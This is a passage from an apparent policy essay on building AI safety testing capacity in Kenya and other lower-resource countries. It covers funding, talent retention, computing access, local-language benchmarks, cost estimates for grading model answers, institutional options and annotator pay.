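Kenya's place also depends heavily on one envoy, Thigo. Besides attending the San Francisco meeting, he opened the JKUAT centre, spoke at a Nairobi forum on computing power and helped launch a civil society network in Delhi. Relying on him gives Kenya a consistent voice abroad, but he could lose the post if the August 2027 general election brings in a new president.

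Foreign governments and multinational companies provide most of the money for AI research in Kenya, according to *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* (Thiga, 2026). The state's National Research Fund did call for AI proposals on cultural heritage in 2025. The national AI strategy needs 152 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion) over five years (Njaaga, 2026, *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*), far more than any testing team would cost.

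### Training people and keeping them

African governments carry out their plans for skills more often than their other AI plans. According to the 2026 index, they had implemented about 66% of their frameworks on labour and skills, but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability.

The Global Center on AI Governance, the South African think tank that produces the index, also runs courses with three South African universities. It expected 200 people for a free online course and accepted more than 1,000, according to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). Its other courses and training programmes have reached over 150 researchers, policymakers and innovators. The university courses cover human rights, ethics, policy and economics. They would help an official write a sensible regulation, but not run an evaluation or examine a suspicious recording. Counting how many graduates were doing the work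 a year later would measure such training better than attendance does.

Paid posts may be as scarce as trained people. When the Center advertised for experts to compile the index, more than 1,000 people applied for about 150 places. This suggests that a modest, properly paid project can attract applicants, though the call was worldwide and so doesn't show how many Africans are available.

Keeping AI researchers is harder because, as Okolo and Raji point out, technology companies in richer countries offer higher salaries and better resources. Kenya faces some of this competition at home, because Microsoft, Google and IBM all have research labs in Nairobi.

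Suppose each specialist has a one-in-four chance of leaving in any year. A country that trains one person then has a 44% chance of having no specialist after two years. If it trains three, the chance of losing all of them is about 8%, provided their departures are independent. They won't be if one grant pays all three and it ends. Training people in small groups on separate contracts is therefore an inexpensive way to reduce the risk of losing every specialist.

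People who emigrate may still contribute. According to Segun and colleagues, universities, civil society groups and experts in the diaspora already do much of the work on AI safety in Africa. A part-time appointment at a university in Nairobi or Accra would let some of these emigrants train successors without moving back.

### Computing power and access to models

Segun and colleagues cite an estimate that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. They argue that this shortage makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models, a core part of many institutes' work.

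Italy and UNDP launched the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in June 2025 to support African AI businesses. In February 2026 the Hub announced 1.5 million hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, for 130 African innovators, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution* (2026) reports that the Hub's programme chose 120 ventures from more than 300 applications and supported them from November 2025 to April 2026.

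Each of the 130 recipients would get about 11,500 chip-hours if the time were divided equally, which is equivalent to 16 chips running nonstop for a month. A start-up could use that to adapt a model to a local language. The scheme focused on climate resilience, voice technology in local languages and food security, and safety testing was not among its aims. The closest thing to safety testing at the forum was a separate programme to help start-ups protect their own systems from hackers.

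Tests of a model's safeguards would need very little of this computing time. Eight GPUs for ten hours would be a generous allowance for running a few hundred prompts on two open-weight models. If the Hub reserved 1% of its 1.5 million hours for such tests, it could support more than 180 of that size.

Testing agents can take far more computing than testing language. The limits in the Network's hacking tests allowed each model almost 3 billion tokens. The 699 prompts of the second exercise would use about 0.7 million tokens, or about 1/4,000 as many, if each prompt and its answer together came to 1,000 tokens. A country with few computers can therefore run language tests now and leave long agent tests to partners.

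A team in Nairobi can download an open-weight model or buy ordinary access to a closed one. Ordinary access lets the team test how a product answers Kenyan customers, but not examine a model before release or with its safeguards removed. The American order of June also showed how suddenly a government can end access for foreigners. Segun and colleagues want an African institute to test locally developed models as well as frontier ones. Local developers are easier to reach, and a regulator can require them to cooperate.

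Chinese companies already supply some of what African governments lack. They publish strong models for anyone to download, and Segun and colleagues report that Huawei planned to invest $430 million in African data centres. In 2024, the American company Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. These investments bring useful capacity, but a testing team that rents its machines from a company whose models it examines depends on that company's goodwill, so it should be able to move its work to another supplier.

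Segun and colleagues also recall a 2020 report that hackers had taken footage from Huawei cameras at the African Union's headquarters. China denied spying. The case shows why governments should decide where to keep sensitive test data before they accept free storage.

### Data in local languages

Kiswahili was the only African language in the Network's second exercise. Segun and colleagues propose benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test questions, in more than 25 African languages. This would leave out most of Africa's around 2,000 languages, but it could still cover a large share of speakers if the languages chosen were widely spoken.

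Companies tend to support languages with many paying customers, and Segun and colleagues warn that this could create new hierarchies among African languages. Public money might do more good if spent on languages that no company plans to support, although each benchmark would then benefit fewer people.

According to the 2026 index, 52 of 135 countries have government-led projects on local languages or cultural inclusion, but few require developers to use diverse data or adapt their systems. Some of the expertise is outside government. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched in Delhi in February 2026, brings together fifteen organisations, including the Masakhane African Languages Hub. A government could pay such a group to write test questions and let it keep control of the data.

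The benchmarks would also support an early warning system to detect deepfakes and coordinated campaigns on social media, in messages and on radio. This is the least convincing part of the plan. Because fakes are rare, most of the system's alarms would be false, and it could not read encrypted messages. Language tests of models are a better place to start because they need no surveillance and produce results within weeks.

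### What one more language costs

The Network's second exercise offers a way to estimate the work of adding a language. Putting its 699 prompts to two models produces 1,398 answers. At an assumed three minutes per answer, one person would need about 70 hours to grade them, and two people grading separately would need 140 hours in total.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Correct machine translations of the prompts | 10 minutes each | 117 |
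| Have a second speaker check them | 5 minutes each | 58 |
| Grade the answers | Two people, 3 minutes per answer | 140 |
| Settle disagreements | 10% of answers, 5 minutes each | 12 |
| Train graders, coordinate and write up | Fixed allowance | 80 |
| **Total** | | **407** |

At $15 an hour the work costs about $6,100, and at $30 about $12,200. If a university adds a third for overheads, the range is roughly $8,000 to $16,000. The estimate leaves out the cost of writing the original prompts and running the models, which Singapore did for everyone in the real exercise. It is based on three minutes per answer, and five minutes would add about 93 hours.

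Agent tests might cost about the same to grade. The third exercise had 156 tasks per language, so testing two agents would produce 312 records. These take longer to read because the grader has to follow each action. If two people each graded every record at 15 minutes apiece, they would need 156 hours in total. Adapting the software tools to the language would be an additional cost.

A full national institute costs far more. Canada gave its AI safety institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, or roughly 7 million US dollars a year. At the higher estimate, all 25 languages in the African proposal would cost about $400,000, less than 6% of Canada's annual budget for its institute.

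The comparison makes the cheaper option look better than it is, because an institute does much more than grade answers. Its staff write new tests, negotiate with developers and can handle material too dangerous to share widely. A single language test also becomes outdated when the next model appears. Repeating it four times a year would take about 1,000 hours, since the team would translate the prompts only once. That is a little over half of a full-time job, which a lower-resource country could reasonably afford.

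### What to test first

The French institute advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise to first identify the decision a test will inform, then run light checks and go deeper only if these show a problem. According to AISI, they should also establish who will make that decision and which results would change the next step, and state the limits of their testing in their reports.

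A Kenyan regulator deciding whether a bank may offer customers a Kiswahili chatbot would need to know whether it helps people commit mobile money fraud or gives customers dangerous advice. With a full set of 699 prompts, graders would spend most of their time on other subjects. Sixty prompts about fraud would take six hours in total if two people each spent three minutes grading every answer.

If the chatbot gives no harmful answers to 60 varied prompts, its true failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 5%, using a common rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of prompts. If it fails 15 times, the estimated rate is 25%, give or take 11 points, which is bad enough to delay the launch and pay for a proper investigation. One or two failures would be harder to interpret, so the team should run more prompts before advising the regulator.

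This approach suits subjects where local knowledge matters and the harm is common. It works poorly for nuclear or biological risks, because a single failure could matter and the tests need secret knowledge. Most lower-resource countries should leave those tests to others and ask for the results. But they then have to trust a partner's summary, and partners don't always share one.

### An institute, a hub, secondments or a university group

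| Arrangement | Rough yearly cost | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | Several million dollars | Continuous testing, sensitive work, talks with developers | Needs many specialists at once |
| Regional hub | Similar in total, shared by members | Shared computers and tests in neighbouring languages | Members must agree on a host and pay every year |
| Secondments | Perhaps $100,000 per person | Learning methods and making contacts | The person may not return |
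| University group | Perhaps $100,000 to $300,000 | Language tests and training successors | Short grants and no power over companies |

The last three rows are rough estimates, and local salaries could change them considerably. A small national institute could also cost less than Canada's.

Southeast Asia has chosen a regional approach. ASEAN leaders endorsed an ASEAN AI Safety Network in October 2025, under Malaysia's chairmanship. Singapore already has an institute, testing software and experience of running joint exercises for others, so a neighbouring country with only two specialists can join existing work. The network does not yet seem to have published any joint tests, so its usefulness is still unproven.

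Africa has no equivalent of Singapore. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute that would test models, study regional risks, advise governments and form local task teams on problems such as misinformation. The idea is sound, but the African Union's AI strategy is not binding, and member states would have to agree on a host and keep funding the institute.

The nearest existing body is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, led by the University of Cape Town and the Global Center. It combines research with training and policy work. In one of its main projects, the hub works with community organisations to record how AI harms women and girls, a subject that the Network's exercises barely covered. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's foreign ministry fund the hub through a multi-year grant.

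Secondments are probably the quickest way to learn how to run an evaluation, since much of the skill is reading logs and noticing what went wrong. A host could keep foreign visitors out of its most sensitive tests and still teach them a great deal. The home country should promise each person a post before they leave, or the scheme will end up recruiting staff for the host.

For most lower-resource countries, the best first step is a university group, with one or two secondments to train its leaders. The group can start by working on one language and one question from a regulator, and join a regional hub later. A country with several universities and an active AI industry, such as Kenya or Nigeria, has a stronger case for a national institute. That institute should be free to examine the government's own systems. The 2026 index documented uses of AI that posed unacceptable risks in Kenya,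 Ghana and Uganda, and an institute inside a ministry might avoid investigating such uses.

### Money that lasts

In 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body proposed a global fund for AI to help countries that cannot pay for skills, data and computing power themselves. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, António Guterres called for $3 billion. Kenya's five-year AI strategy alone would cost about 40% of that. The $3 billion is a target, and contributions would be voluntary. On 1 July, Guterres was still promising to set out proposals on capacity "soon", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

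Four days later, university and other AI centres from four continents launched a UN-supported Artificial Intelligence Capacity Development Network in Geneva, with JKUAT among the founders. It relies on in-kind contributions such as training, datasets and computing capacity. The Saudi newspaper Okaz describes what may be the same network under another name, and says it originated with a UNESCO-sponsored centre in Riyadh, the Saudi data authority and Kenya.

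Contributions in kind are easier to obtain than cash because a company can give away spare capacity. But GPU hours cannot be used to pay annotators, cloud credits expire, and free courses built on one company's products can leave an institute dependent on those products. A testing team needs a small amount of cash every year more than a large donation of computing time.

The largest figure in circulation is for job creation rather than safety research. UNDP, the AI Hub and the African Development Bank are designing an initiative that could mobilise up to $10 billion and create up to 45 million African jobs by 2035. That is about $222 per job, so most of the investment needed to create the jobs would have to come from elsewhere. The initiative also covers technical support for AI policies and data infrastructure, and part of that support could pay for testing if African governments asked for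 it.

Even a well-run project can lose a funder for reasons unrelated to its work. IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* lists USAID, the American aid agency, among the funders of the index's 2024 edition. The US government closed the agency in 2025, and USAID is not listed as a funder of the second edition, which went ahead with Canadian and British money. Several funders whose contracts end in different years would protect a small institute better than one generous donor.

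### A seat where decisions are made

Kenya's fraud tasks show that a country's membership in the Network can change what gets tested. Without Kenya, the other testers might not have thought of mobile money scams.

Broader African participation might change the definition of safety. Segun and colleagues count job losses, electronic waste and the water used by data centres as safety issues, and the Network has tested none of these. It could hear from the countries that think these subjects urgent without putting them all into one testing programme. Some evaluators would fairly object to such a programme, on the grounds that a body covering every harm from AI would cover none of them well.

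The Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network, which has German support, gives officials from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India a cheaper way to take part in international discussions of AI policy. At the Delhi summit, it held a closed meeting on infrastructure, regulation and safety. Officials can share what they have learned without a rich country setting the agenda, though they have no control over what frontier AI developers do.

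An African Union forum might give African countries more weight. Segun and colleagues want it to meet every year for at least ten years, publish an annual report on risks and incidents, and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 members. Negotiation is the most valuable of these functions, because few companies would change a product when one small country objected, but a common demand from 55 states for test access or support in local languages would be harder to refuse. The forum would fail if it produced only another annual declaration. The World AI Cooperation Organization, with its founding votes for developing countries, already competes for the same officials' time.

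### Donors and annotators

Critics say that donors decide what capacity-building is for, and evidence from Africa partly supports them. IDRC and the British foreign ministry fund the responsible AI index and the African Hub. According to Njaaga, they also helped develop Kenya's AI strategy, along with Germany and the EU. An IDRC employee co-wrote the African agenda. The index counts national strategies in a country's favour, so donors may help write a strategy and then fund the study that rewards it.

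There is no sign that this distorted the findings. The agenda criticises the strategies of both American and Chinese companies in Africa, and Canada scores lower in the index than Uruguay. The subtler problem is that some questions go unstudied because nobody funds them. Company money raises a more direct concern. Google, which sells cloud services that African data protection authorities may have to regulate, partnered with the Global Center on training for those authorities and on a white paper about cloud policy. The Center disclosed the arrangement, which is the minimum it should do. Donors could go further by funding a local institution's general budget and letting a local board choose the tests.

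Low pay for annotators is a separate, well-documented objection. In January 2023, TIME reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, through a contractor, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. People who take part in a joint safety test have to read similar material. If organisers rely on volunteers or the cheapest contractor, poorer countries do the unpleasant work while richer ones write the report.

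There is little excuse for such low pay. The estimated 407 hours of grading per language would cost about $800 at $2 an hour and $6,100 at $15. Any institute in the Network could easily afford the difference of about $5,300. Fair treatment also includes counselling for people who grade disturbing answers, and credit as authors for those who find the errors. The graders of the Telugu and Kiswahili tests were doing research, since they supplied much of the evidence that judge models are unreliable.

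### Whether basic needs should come first

Some people think a poor country should spend nothing on AI safety while it lacks clinics, teachers and electricity. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. A model that most citizens never use can hardly be their government's most urgent problem. Skilled people are also scarce, and a statistician who is testing chatbots is unavailable to analyse malaria data.

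The objection is strong against expensive plans. A low-income country would struggle to justify a $7 million institute, or a national computing centre with no clear users. Kenya, which is richer than most of its neighbours, should also have to show how what its 152 billion shillings would buy compares with what the same money would buy if spent on schools.

The argument against spending on AI safety is much weaker when the expense is an occasional test that costs $16,000 or less. Governments and donors are already putting AI into health, farming and education, and an unreliable medical chatbot in a clinic is a health problem. AI-enabled fraud also reaches people who have never used a chatbot. Segun and colleagues describe criminals in Ghana who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile money scams, which can target anyone with a phone.

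A health ministry that buys an AI system could use a small part of the contract to pay a local university to test the system in the languages patients speak. If the ministry is not buying one, it can reasonably spend the money on nurses.
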